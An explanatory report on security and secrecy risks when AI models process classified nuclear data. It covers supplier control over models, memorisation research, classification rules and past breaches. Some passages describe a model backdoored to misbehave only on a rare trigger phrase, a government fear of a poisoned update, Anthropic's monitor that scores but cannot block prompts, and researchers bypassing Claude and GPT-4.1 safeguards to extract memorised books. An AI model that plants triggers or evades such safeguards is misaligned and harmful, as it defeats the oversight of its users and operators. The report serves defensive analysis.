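Adding an AI model to a classified cloud brings in another supplier, which may have more or less power than the cloud operator. Two companies have disclosed enough about their Pentagon work to show that the terms vary widely. Neither set of terms covers the Energy Department's laboratories.

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work at the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the main conditions:

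- The models run only in a cloud, and OpenAI does not install them on "edge" devices, meaning equipment in the field.
- OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other controls around the model. It runs and updates the classifiers, which are programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds.
- Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop".
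- OpenAI can terminate the contract if the government breaks its terms.

OpenAI says the purpose of its classifiers is to verify for itself that nobody crosses its limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The classifiers need readable text to do this, so software under OpenAI's control must process the department's prompts or the model's replies. OpenAI's employees don't necessarily read them. A classifier could run inside the classified network and report only the number of violations, or it could pass whole conversations to the cleared researchers. OpenAI does not disclose which of these happens, who holds the encryption keys or where the logs go.

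OpenAI's power to change the system is clearer. It could in effect end one use of the model while the contract continued by adding a classifier that changes what the system will answer. OpenAI has a legal right to terminate the contract, but it does not explain whether it could also switch the model off. It also does not name the cloud. At the time of the deal, its models were not yet available on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

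Anthropic kept much less control over Claude Gov, the version of its model for national security users that it supplied to the Pentagon. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor and cannot afterwards "access, alter, or shut down" it or see the prompts. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, which were purely contractual.

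In an April filing, covered in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic denied having any kind of "kill switch". It had an obvious interest in saying so, because it was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. But the government's lawyers eventually stopped contesting the denial and told the district court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

For nuclear data, choosing between these two arrangements means trading secrecy against protection from misuse. OpenAI presents its control as protection against misuse by the government, and it may well be, but the same control exposes classified work to another company's software and perhaps its staff. A weapons laboratory that wants no outsider to see its prompts has to use a model whose maker cannot check how the laboratory uses it.

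### The risk in the next version

The Anthropic dispute also shows that a supplier still controls what goes into its updates even when the customer has cut off its access. On 17 March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with the company, declared that its leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he dropped that argument and wrote only about updates. The government then argued that Anthropic might deliberately poison a new version before delivering it.

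To do that, Anthropic would have to train a replacement and persuade the Pentagon to install it. Before approving any new version of Claude, the department and the cloud companies test it with realistic prompts and compare its answers with known baselines and human answers. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported from a hearing in the parallel case that the government was still worried the software might contain "red line" restrictions it did not know about. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission. That is probably true, but the military might approve a version whose flaws it had failed to notice.

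The two courts reached different results. In August the district judge, Rita Lin, found no basis for suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. She said that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law, reasoning that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

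Lin's observation is more useful here because it applies equally to Amazon, OpenAI or a chip manufacturer. Tests cover only a sample of a model's behaviour, so a model trained to misbehave only when it meets a rare phrase could pass. A cautious customer can at least keep using an old model until it trusts the new one. Delaying updates to cloud software is riskier, because it can leave a known security hole open.

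### The same document on a laboratory's own machine

At Los Alamos, the report on the ageing explosive would never have to leave government computers. The engineer would type into a chat window on a desktop computer, the text would go over a closed network to the Venado supercomputer, and o3 would return a summary. Vox describes these computers as having no connection to the wider internet. Because the laboratory runs Venado, it would ordinarily hold the keys and keep any logs on its own disks, with no commercial control plane involved. A newer model would presumably be delivered as o3 was, in locked briefcases under guard.

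The model also cannot access some of the data at Los Alamos. A Vox reporter saw a library of magnetic tapes holding nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network.

OpenAI therefore has no technical means of reading or copying the report unless someone at the laboratory shows or sends it to the company. It can change the model only by offering a new version, which the laboratory can decline. It is less certain whether OpenAI can end the service. The weights are a file that would still work if OpenAI went bankrupt, but a supplier can build in an expiry date, and a contract can require the customer to delete the file by a set date. Neither side has published the terms of their agreement. OpenAI could in any case stop supplying new models, which would hurt the laboratory more each year as o3 fell further behind.

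The table compares the usual arrangements, though individual contracts can depart from them.

| | Commercial AI service | Air-gapped government cloud | Laboratory's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption keys | Provider, unless the customer negotiates otherwise | Government or provider, depending on the contract | Laboratory |
| Control plane | Provider | Provider's cleared staff | No commercial one; laboratory staff run the machine |
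| Prompts and logs | Provider's servers | Inside the isolated site | Laboratory's disks |
| Updates | Provider installs them when it likes | Provider writes them; cleared staff check them and bring them in | Supplier delivers a new copy; laboratory decides whether to use it |
| Can the provider read the document? | Yes | A few cleared employees might | Not unless laboratory staff share it |
| Can it copy the document out? | Yes | Only through an approved transfer or by smuggling | Not unless laboratory staff send it |
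| Can it change the software? | Yes, at once | Yes, after a delay and checks | Only by supplying a new version |
| Can it end the service? | Yes, at once | Yes, by withdrawing staff and support | Not remotely; licence terms unknown |

### Does the laboratory work require giving secrets to OpenAI?

At Los Alamos, the partnership does not require giving secrets to OpenAI, contrary to Guerra and Khlaaf's claim. An engineer who enters a report into a copy of o3 on a government computer gives nothing to OpenAI, just as typing a secret into an offline word processor gives nothing to the software's maker. The same would be true if the laboratory's own staff fine-tuned the model there, because OpenAI would not have the new weights unless the laboratory provided them.

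The mistake seems to come from assuming that every deployment runs in a commercial cloud. Guerra and Khlaaf describe AI companies as controlling nuclear data "through models residing within their cloud infrastructure". That could fit the Lloyd's Register project, where Microsoft probably processes the documents. It doesn't fit Venado, where o3 was running on a classified network, as Los Alamos National Laboratory had announced more than two months before *Fission for Algorithms* appeared.

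A weaker version of their claim is still plausible, partly because OpenAI promised that its cleared researchers would carry out reviews. Also, if o3 kept giving poor answers about an explosive, an OpenAI engineer called in to help would probably need to see the questions. A few cleared people would then know some details, which would be a disclosure, though a much smaller one than if the company possessed an archive.

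Later projects could also have different terms, because OpenAI's memorandum with the Energy Department leaves the rules for future work to follow-on agreements. The company has a commercial reason to ask for more feedback in those agreements, since it can't easily improve a model on problems it never sees.

### What is still unknown about Amazon's weapons cloud

The missing details matter most for the S/RD Enterprise Cloud, because it very probably contains warhead designs and a company supplies the infrastructure. If NNSA keeps the master keys on its own device and uses confidential computing, Amazon's staff might maintain the machines without being able to read any design files. If Amazon's key service holds the keys and its administrators can log in to running machines, some of its cleared employees could read much of what the weapons laboratories and factories store there. What NNSA and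 Amazon have announced is consistent with either arrangement.

NNSA has good reason to keep some of this secret, because a detailed plan of where the keys are would help an attacker. But it could disclose with little risk whether a government official has to approve each update, whether Amazon's employees have standing access to readable data or must ask each time, and roughly how long the cloud would keep running if Amazon withdrew its people. Los Alamos can probably go on using o3 without OpenAI's help for as long as Venado works and the licence allows. NNSA could do without Amazon's help only if it has kept usable copies of the files elsewhere or trained its own staff to run Amazon's system.

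## Does a model keep the nuclear data it is given?

A laboratory that stops using a cloud provider can take its files with it and have the provider delete the copies. If anyone has trained a model on those files, deleting them may not remove all the data, because the model's weights can still contain some of it. Whether the weights retain any data depends mainly on how it reached the model.

### Prompts, searchable stores and training

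A prompt does not change a model's weights, but a report that an engineer pastes into the prompt may remain in logs, saved conversations and, in some services, a file of notes that the software adds to later prompts. These are ordinary records, so an administrator can find and delete them.

Many organisations also connect the model to a searchable store of documents. A program cuts each document into passages, turns each passage into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and saves the lists in an index. When someone asks a question, the program finds the passages closest to it in meaning and pastes them into the prompt. The weights still don't change, but the store holds the full text until the laboratory deletes it. The index needs the same protection as the documents, because researchers have reconstructed short passages almost exactly from such lists. One advantage of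 a store for secret material is that the laboratory can set permissions for each document and remove files later.

Training a model on a report changes the model's weights. The report's effect is spread over a huge number of them, so nobody can find it and delete it. The only sure remedy is to go back to a version from before the training, or to train again without the report.

### How researchers measure memorisation

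*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorisation from extraction. Extraction means getting a model to reproduce specific training text in its output. Memorisation is broader, because it also covers text that someone might recover only by examining the model's weights. Extracting a long, distinctive passage therefore proves that the model had memorised it, but a model may also have memorised text that an attempt fails to extract.

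The usual test starts with 100 tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one). Researchers prompt the model with the first 50 and check whether it returns the next 50 exactly. Many studies do this once per passage, with the model always choosing the likeliest next token. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, argue that this undercounts the risk, because commercial models usually choose with some randomness and a user can ask many times. If one query returns a passage with probability p, then n independent queries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of getting the passage at least once is

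1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 0.1% chance of returning a passage on each query, it has about a 63% chance of returning it at least once in 1,000 queries, and about a 95% chance in 3,000. In one of the paper's examples, a model did not return a passage when it always chose the most likely next token, but had a 16.2% chance of returning it when it chose with some randomness.

A probability of 0.001 is high for a 50-token passage. The model has to give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average, which rarely happens unless it has memorised the text. Cooper and colleagues use 0.001 as their threshold for that reason.

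These tests assume that the person asking already has the text just before the secret. This could happen, since governments often release old reports with the sensitive parts blacked out. Hayes and colleagues point out that someone who extracts a credit card number can check it elsewhere. But a foreign engineer who gets a plausible dimension for a warhead component would find it much harder to tell whether it came from the model's training data or was made up.

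### What the measurements show

Between 2019 and 2022, Carlini and colleagues showed that language models repeat some of their training text, and that they repeat more of it when the model is larger or the text appears more often in the training data. Later studies show that the effect is uneven. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with publicly available weights on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that it could produce nearly the whole book from a few opening words.

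Commercial safeguards don't reliably prevent models from reproducing text they were trained on. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers tried to extract the same novel from each model, counting only long, nearly exact passages. They recovered 95.8% of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in the other two. Most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books yielded 10% or less.

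Fine-tuning experiments are a better guide to a classified archive than famous novels, which are copied and quoted all over the internet. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained four small models on 75,000 ordinary examples mixed with 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before each of these items. Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, returned 46.9% of the items that appeared five times in the data and 88.1% of those that appeared ten times. Gemma-3-1B returned almost none at ten repetitions and 61.7% at fifty. In a separate run that used the same 50 items at every repetition count, Gemma-2-2B returned none at one repetition and 98% at fifty.

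The results were less clear for hospital records. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries and tried to extract patients' names. How often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. They suspect that context and the name's usefulness for the task mattered more.

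The two experiments are compatible. Noor and colleagues trained their models to produce the secret as the answer, while the names in Szep and colleagues' experiment appeared only in the material the model read. A weapons laboratory would probably train models in both ways. If it trains a model to answer questions about component dimensions, those dimensions are more at risk than an engineer's name at the top of a report. Both teams used small models, so their percentages shouldn't be applied directly to a model the size of o3. Szep and colleagues found that larger models reproduced more personal information overall, but that fine-tuning did not consistently increase the amount in models with 8 to 12 billion weights.

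Storage capacity is unlikely to limit how much nuclear data a model keeps. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, based on measurements of models with up to 1.5 billion weights. If that figure held for a model with 70 billion weights, the model could store roughly 31 gigabytes, enough for the plain text of several hundred thousand reports. Its original training would already have used much of that space, however.

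### Repeating a report and learning from it

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that a model trained on sensitive nuclear data will embed representations of the data and, as a result, "potential nuclear capabilities". As evidence that training data can be extracted, they cite a study of image generators. The newer work on text supports them better than that study does, although it shows that models memorise only some of their training text.

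Gaining a capability from data is different from memorising the data. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on reports of how an explosive ages at 20, 30 and 40 degrees. A model that has memorised the reports can repeat their results, while one that has learned from them can also estimate what happens at 35 degrees, which none of them covers. It may be able to do this without repeating a single sentence from the reports, and a model that recites every report may still get 35 degrees wrong. Morris and colleagues measure separately what a model has stored about a particular dataset and what it has learned about the process that produced the data.

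Only testing a model on unfamiliar problems before and after training would show that the training had embedded nuclear skill. Guerra and Khlaaf cite no such test, and no weapons laboratory appears to have published one. Still, their conclusion is probably right about training that works. The laboratories are building Chandler because commercial models do badly on the laboratories' specialised questions, and they would have little reason to continue if training on their data made no difference. The conclusion doesn't apply to a model that only reads secrets in prompts or from a store, because such a model loses the extra ability when it no longer has the documents.

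The skill a model gains would also depend on the data it was trained on. Westinghouse's bertha, trained on the company's own reactor files, might help a competitor design or license a reactor, but those files wouldn't enable it to design a warhead.

### Three partial remedies

The easiest remedy is deduplication, or removing repeated text before training. *FictionalQA* (2025), a paper on how models memorise and acquire knowledge, reports from earlier research that careful deduplication reduces memorisation and often also improves the model. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found that models memorised passages from old books only after a fair number of repetitions. But in a weapons archive, the same measurement may appear in a drawing, a test report and twenty memos, each worded differently, so software that removes matching text would leave most of them in.

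Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The training software limits how far each example can move the weights, then adds random noise. Noor and colleagues used ε = 5 and extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts, but the models performed worse. The table combines all repetition levels and gives accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score about 33%.

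| Model | Secrets extracted, ordinary training | Secrets extracted, differential privacy | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35% | 0% | 79% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 46% | 0% | 87% | 74% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7% | 0% | 75% | 58% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 5% | 0% | 54% | 32% |

The formal guarantee is weaker than these zeros suggest. With ε = 5, one record can still multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 148. If 50 records contain the same secret, the exponent rises to 250 and the limit is too high to protect it. The noise blocked the extraction attempts by Noor and colleagues, who warn that other attempts might succeed. On the hospital data, Szep and colleagues found that differential privacy cut one measure of leakage by more than 60%, but that training was unstable and results varied widely between runs.

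Differential privacy also protects only the data used in training that applies it. Google originally trained VaultGemma this way, and *VaultGemma* (2025) reports no detectable memorisation, though the model is less useful than ordinary ones. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it without differential privacy, they could extract 45.8% of the new secrets that they had repeated 50 times in the fine-tuning data. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a model originally trained with differential privacy will protect the data it adds later.

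Differential privacy has a further limit for weapons work, because it hides what is peculiar to one record but lets the model learn what many records have in common. It therefore does not hide a design principle that appears throughout the archive. The laboratory wants the model to learn such a principle, but that principle may also be the most valuable secret in the archive.

The third remedy is a filter that blocks memorised text in the model's replies. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) showed that blocking exact matches is not enough, because models can produce slightly altered versions. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found that approximate memorisation was about 24 times as common as exact memorisation, although the Gemma 3 models memorised less than their predecessors. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language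 models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no chance of repeating exactly but an 86% chance of repeating with a few small changes.

Small errors can matter more in engineering data than in a novel, because a single wrong digit may stop a component from working. But a filter that looks for sentences from the archive would also miss the correct digit if it appeared in a new sentence. A filter that looked for the numbers themselves would need a list of them, and that list would be as sensitive as the archive. Neither filter would help if someone copied the model's weights and ran them without it.

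### When harmless facts add up

A model can also produce a secret that was in none of its documents. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), two unclassified facts may become classified by association, when someone combines them in a particular way. For example, one public document might name a material and another might describe a part, while the fact that the part contains the material is secret. A large collection of unclassified items may also become classified by compilation, because of its selection, arrangement or completeness.

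People have always been able to make such connections, but a model connected to a large store can search thousands of documents for every question. The user may not realise that the answer is more sensitive than its sources. This could happen with an ordinary search tool, without any training on the data or a leak. The danger is mainly with weapons data. Civil reactor information is mostly unclassified, though a tool that combined a plant's layout, guard routines and alarm records could still help an intruder.

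A post on a Canisius University blog considers what would happen if a model on a Secret network produced a Top Secret answer. It suggests having a second model on a higher network check the answers, but concludes that if the check found Top Secret information, the first model would become Top Secret too, and staff would have to take it offline and start cleaning the machine. This is one writer's view of the rules, and the remedy may be excessive if the model only combined documents from a store. In that case, deleting the answer and restricting some of the documents might be enough. If the connection came from the model's weights, removing it would not be so simple.

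The regulations rely on people to catch these cases. Staff must protect anything that might contain Restricted Data at the highest classification level it could warrant until a person trained as a classifier has reviewed it. They can treat drafts as working papers, but a classifier must review any draft that leaves the group that produced it, goes into permanent files or is kept for more than 180 days. If those rules apply to AI conversations, a laboratory that keeps its logs for a year could have a very large number of conversations to review.

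### Would the weights themselves be classified?

Weights trained on Restricted Data would probably be classified, at least until someone showed otherwise. The Code of Federal Regulations defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. The definitions cover representations of data "regardless of physical form", though they don't mention AI models. If a model can reproduce a passage of Restricted Data, its weights reveal that passage.

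The harder case is a model trained on Restricted Data from which nobody has extracted anything. Google's reports on Gemma 3 and VaultGemma say that a model memorises attributes of its training data that sometimes let it generate the same text, but deny that it "contains" the data in the sense of holding a copy. Cooper and colleagues quote the opposite view, that text a model can reproduce must be in its weights because "there is nowhere else it could be". This dispute matters less for nuclear secrets than for copyright, because the words "or reveals" cover both accounts. But the regulations set no probability below which a model stops revealing a secret. A one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the secret would be a security concern, but at one in a trillion a correct output would be hard to tell from a lucky guess.

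A reviewer can't tell what a model has retained by reading its weights, and tests would not settle the matter. Noor and colleagues checked whether three common statistical signs of memorisation could predict which secrets they would extract from four models. With the results from all four models pooled, the signs scored between 0.54 and 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A cautious reviewer would therefore keep the weights at the classification level of the most sensitive training data. Everforth ECS, a contractor that sells security services, states in *Securing Sensitive AI* that models "inherit the same classification" as their data. This oversimplifies the law, but it is a sensible default.

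Classified weights would be much harder to move and reuse. A company could not take them back to its ordinary servers, build them into its next commercial model or let uncleared engineers repair them. If the laboratories trained a model like Chandler on classified data, they could exchange versions of it only over classified lines. Matter containing Restricted Data is never declassified automatically, so the weights could remain secret long after the model was obsolete. Even if a model were trained only on unclassified archives, officials could in principle classify it as a compilation.

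Even inside a classified network, staff are allowed to see only what their jobs require. A searchable store can apply this rule to each document, but a trained model has the same weights for every user. Fortune (2026) describes the same problem for companies that want to train on confidential data without exposing it to the wrong people. The simplest solution is to train separate models for separate groups, which costs more and loses some of the benefit of combining their data.

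### Has any company trained on classified data?

In March 2026 the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train models on classified data, which no generative AI company was publicly known to have done. MIT Technology Review broke the story in a report reproduced in OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. It called such training "a new development" and said that models such as Claude were already answering questions in classified settings. The training would take place in an accredited data centre, where staff would pair a copy of a model with the classified data, according to beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. The Decoder adds that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, company employees would need security clearances to see it, and trials with unclassified data would come first.

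Owning the data does not determine who keeps the copy of the model trained on it. If the Pentagon keeps that copy inside the data centre, the company may gain experience without any secrets entering its own model's weights. If the company can take away the trained weights, or even small adjustments to them, it may take the secrets as well.

In May, eight companies received approval to use models on the Pentagon's classified networks (Breaking Defense, 2026). This approval does not amount to permission to train models on the data those networks hold. None of the Energy Department's announced deals is known to let a company train a model on Restricted Data. The laboratories could do such training themselves, using Chandler or a copy of o3, and might not announce it.

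## How could the data be stolen or altered?

Even on a classified network, someone could carry out weapons data and trained models, break in or tamper with them. No theft of nuclear weapons data from a commercial cloud is publicly known, though a government that discovered one might well keep it secret. But the companies and agencies involved have had serious security failures, which happened in quite different ways.

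### People with legitimate access

Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer for the US Navy, was cleared to read Restricted Data on submarine reactors. By his own account, he smuggled documents past security checkpoints a few pages at a time over several years. In 2020 he wrote to a foreign government and offered to sell them. The FBI's investigation began when it obtained his letter, not with an alarm at his workplace. An agent posing as a buyer paid him for memory cards, and the FBI was apparently his only buyer. In November 2022 a court sentenced him to more than 19 years in prison.

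Someone like Toebbe could take far more from a cloud, where an administrator with permission to open many files could copy thousands in an afternoon. A trained model is also easy to carry. One with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. But a well-run cloud, unlike a filing cabinet, logs every file that each account opens and can flag an engineer who reads files outside his project. The logs help only if somebody checks them and the administrators can't edit them.

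Carelessness can also expose secrets. In March 2024 the contractor that runs the Special Technologies Laboratory, an NNSA site in Santa Barbara, discovered classified information on unapproved computer systems, according to a letter from the Department of Energy (2025). The letter does not specify whether these were laptops, office servers or a commercial online service. NNSA issued a preliminary notice of violation on 16 October 2026. It gave one of the four violations the highest severity rating and proposed a penalty of $196,350, which the contractor can contest. Santa Barbara Independent's *Santa Barbara Nuclear Lab Cited for Major Security Failure* (2026) reports that officials have not identified the information or confirmed whether any unauthorised person saw it. The severity rating doesn't show whether anyone did, because it covers a high potential for harm as well as actual harm.

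An easy-to-use approved cloud might prevent some of these mistakes, since people tend to improvise when the official system is slow or doesn't connect them to a colleague at another site.

### A stolen key at Microsoft

In May and June 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of senior US officials without their passwords. When a person logs in to a cloud service, the provider issues a digital pass signed with a secret key. The rest of the service then lets in anyone whose pass has a valid signature. The hackers had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, so they could forge passes. The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for personal accounts, but an error in Microsoft's software made business and government mailboxes accept it too.

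The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel of officials and outside experts set up to study serious incidents, published *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in 2024. It found that the hackers had reached the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The mail was unclassified, and nothing in the Board's account concerns nuclear data.

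The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Other large cloud companies already protected their keys with safeguards that Microsoft lacked. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed logs that it paid extra for. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key.

An air-gapped cloud has its own accounts and keys, so a key stolen from a public cloud should not work there, and an intruder would first have to get onto the isolated network. But this kind of separation can fail. Microsoft overlooked a software error that let intruders use a stolen key for personal accounts to get into government email.

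### Suppliers and their staff

In 2020, hackers whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence officers slipped malicious code into an update for SolarWinds' network management software. Customers installed the update because it came from the real supplier with a valid signature. A source quoted by Fortune (2020) said that NNSA was among the targets and that the hack affected unclassified systems. The Energy Department denied that the hack had affected national security work, and it disconnected the vulnerable software, DW reported.

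Staff who bring updates into an air-gapped cloud could have made the same mistake, since checking that the update was authentic would not have exposed the malicious code. Isolation would still have limited the theft, because the code needed an internet connection to receive the hackers' instructions and send data back.

A supplier's employees can pose a risk even if its software is sound. In July 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. Only US citizens with clearances could access the most sensitive of these systems, so Microsoft paired the engineers with cleared Americans called "digital escorts". The engineers sent commands for repairs, and the escorts entered them. The escorts often lacked the skill to judge what the commands would do, and some were former military personnel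 with little coding experience.

The arrangement had lasted nearly a decade and had been critical to Microsoft winning federal cloud business. Microsoft said it had told the government about it, but the security plan it submitted to the Pentagon, which ProPublica obtained, did not mention China or foreign engineers.

The systems held sensitive data below the classified level, and ProPublica did not report a theft. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a "letter of concern" to Microsoft and an investigation into whether any of the engineers had compromised national security. The outcome of the investigation does not appear to be public. In September 2025 the Pentagon banned companies from using staff based in China on its systems and told them to keep records of maintenance by their other foreign engineers.

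The ban removes the most obvious danger, but it does not close the skill gap between the people who write software and the people who check it. The same gap may exist for the cleared staff who check updates for an air-gapped cloud.

### The breach of Cloud One

Hackers have also broken into the control plane of Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, which combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Stone and Satter (2026) reported in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, published by the news agency Reuters on 27 November 2026, that the intruders got in through a software flaw. One of their sources compared the control plane to a universal remote. In theory, the intruders could have used it to check which aircraft were fit to fly or where spare parts were going.

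The platform runs one program that combines air defence radar data from across North America and another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force sites. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they took anything. In response, according to Reuters' sources, the Air Force stopped moving office software to the platform, some administrators lost their rights, and staff could not update programs already running there, just as technology companies were disclosing a new batch of serious flaws.

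The Associated Press' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026) gives a much calmer account, citing one anonymous source who called the breach a minor nuisance. The source said that it had not affected any classified or mission-critical system and that the military had dealt with the threat. The two accounts are compatible, since hackers could reach the control plane of an unclassified platform without getting into any classified system. But the source dated the break-in to early 2026, whereas Reuters' sources said that staff discovered it only in the past month or so. If both are right, the intruders may have had access for more than six months.

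Neither article mentions nuclear weapons, but the breach matters here because the Air Force operates nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and even unclassified maintenance records might show which aircraft are ready. Using four providers gave less protection than one might expect, because an intruder who reaches a shared administrative layer may not need to break into each company separately. Amazon's cloud for NNSA has only one provider, and if it is air-gapped, hackers could not reach its control plane from the internet as they might on a connected platform.

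### Changing data instead of taking it

The best-known case of nuclear sabotage by computer is Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010. It got into Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on a USB stick or a contractor's laptop, even though the plant's control systems were cut off from the internet by an "air gap". *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Ralph Langner's analysis of the code, describes how one version interfered with the centrifuges' valves while replaying recordings of normal readings to the operators. Stuxnet carried its instructions with it, so it didn't need to communicate with its makers. Spies also have to get data out, so an air gap is a better defence against spying than against sabotage.

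An intruder could also do harm without being noticed by altering stored nuclear data. A changed figure in a cooling calculation might hide a fault in a reactor's licensing file. A changed measurement might make an ageing warhead component look sound, or lead engineers to replace a sound one. No public report suggests that the hackers in the Microsoft, SolarWinds or Cloud One incidents altered any nuclear data, but investigators would have to compare the files with trusted copies to be sure.

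The usual defence is a digital fingerprint, a short number that a program calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters a single character. The laboratory has to keep the fingerprints somewhere the intruder can't reach, because someone who controls the whole cloud could replace both the file and its fingerprint. Fingerprints also work for a finished model's weights. They don't help if someone corrupts the training documents before the laboratory records their fingerprints, because the model will then learn from the false version and its own fingerprint will look normal.

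### Data copied now and read later

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Their statement does not name the weak algorithms or indicate how much computing power an attack would need.

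Most encrypted connections begin with two computers agreeing on a key by exchanging messages that an eavesdropper can see. This is safe as long as nobody can solve the mathematical problem needed to work out the key from those messages. A spy who records the session today and learns to solve the problem in 2040 can then read everything the computers sent. Intelligence agencies call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Files on a disk are usually safer because the common methods for encrypting stored data don't depend on the same kind of problem, though a file's key may have been sent over a connection that does.

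The National Security Agency's (NSA's) *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023) warned of this strategy when the expected threat was a future quantum computer. Now AI has found some of the weaknesses. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, which sets encryption rules for the government's most sensitive networks, urged their operators to speed up the switch to post-quantum cryptography. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the agency told them to list everything that depends on the older methods, plan to replace equipment where necessary, and give priority to the signatures that prove low-level software is genuine. An attacker who could forge those signatures could pass off a malicious update as the supplier's own, and so alter data as well as steal it.

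The government's statements differed somewhat in tone. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the NSA called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat", while a joint statement from the NSA and two other agencies on the same day said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true if an attack is possible in principle but still takes a lot of resources. The difference matters less for information that must stay secret for a long time.

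The cryptographer Michele Mosca put this as a simple inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to switch to better encryption, and z the years until an opponent can break the old kind. Data is at risk if

x + y > z

Copying encrypted data now and decrypting it years later is mainly a danger for weapon designs, enrichment know-how and the few military records that stay accurate for years, such as how a command system is built. Suppose a warhead design must stay secret for 40 years after it is sent, switching to new encryption takes four years, and an opponent will be able to break the old encryption 20 years from now. The last design file sent under the old encryption would become readable 16 years after it was sent, with 24 years of required secrecy left. A submarine's position is useful to an attacker for perhaps a few days, so an opponent who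 could read it only after 20 years would gain almost nothing. Switching to new encryption protects future traffic but not the copies a spy already has.

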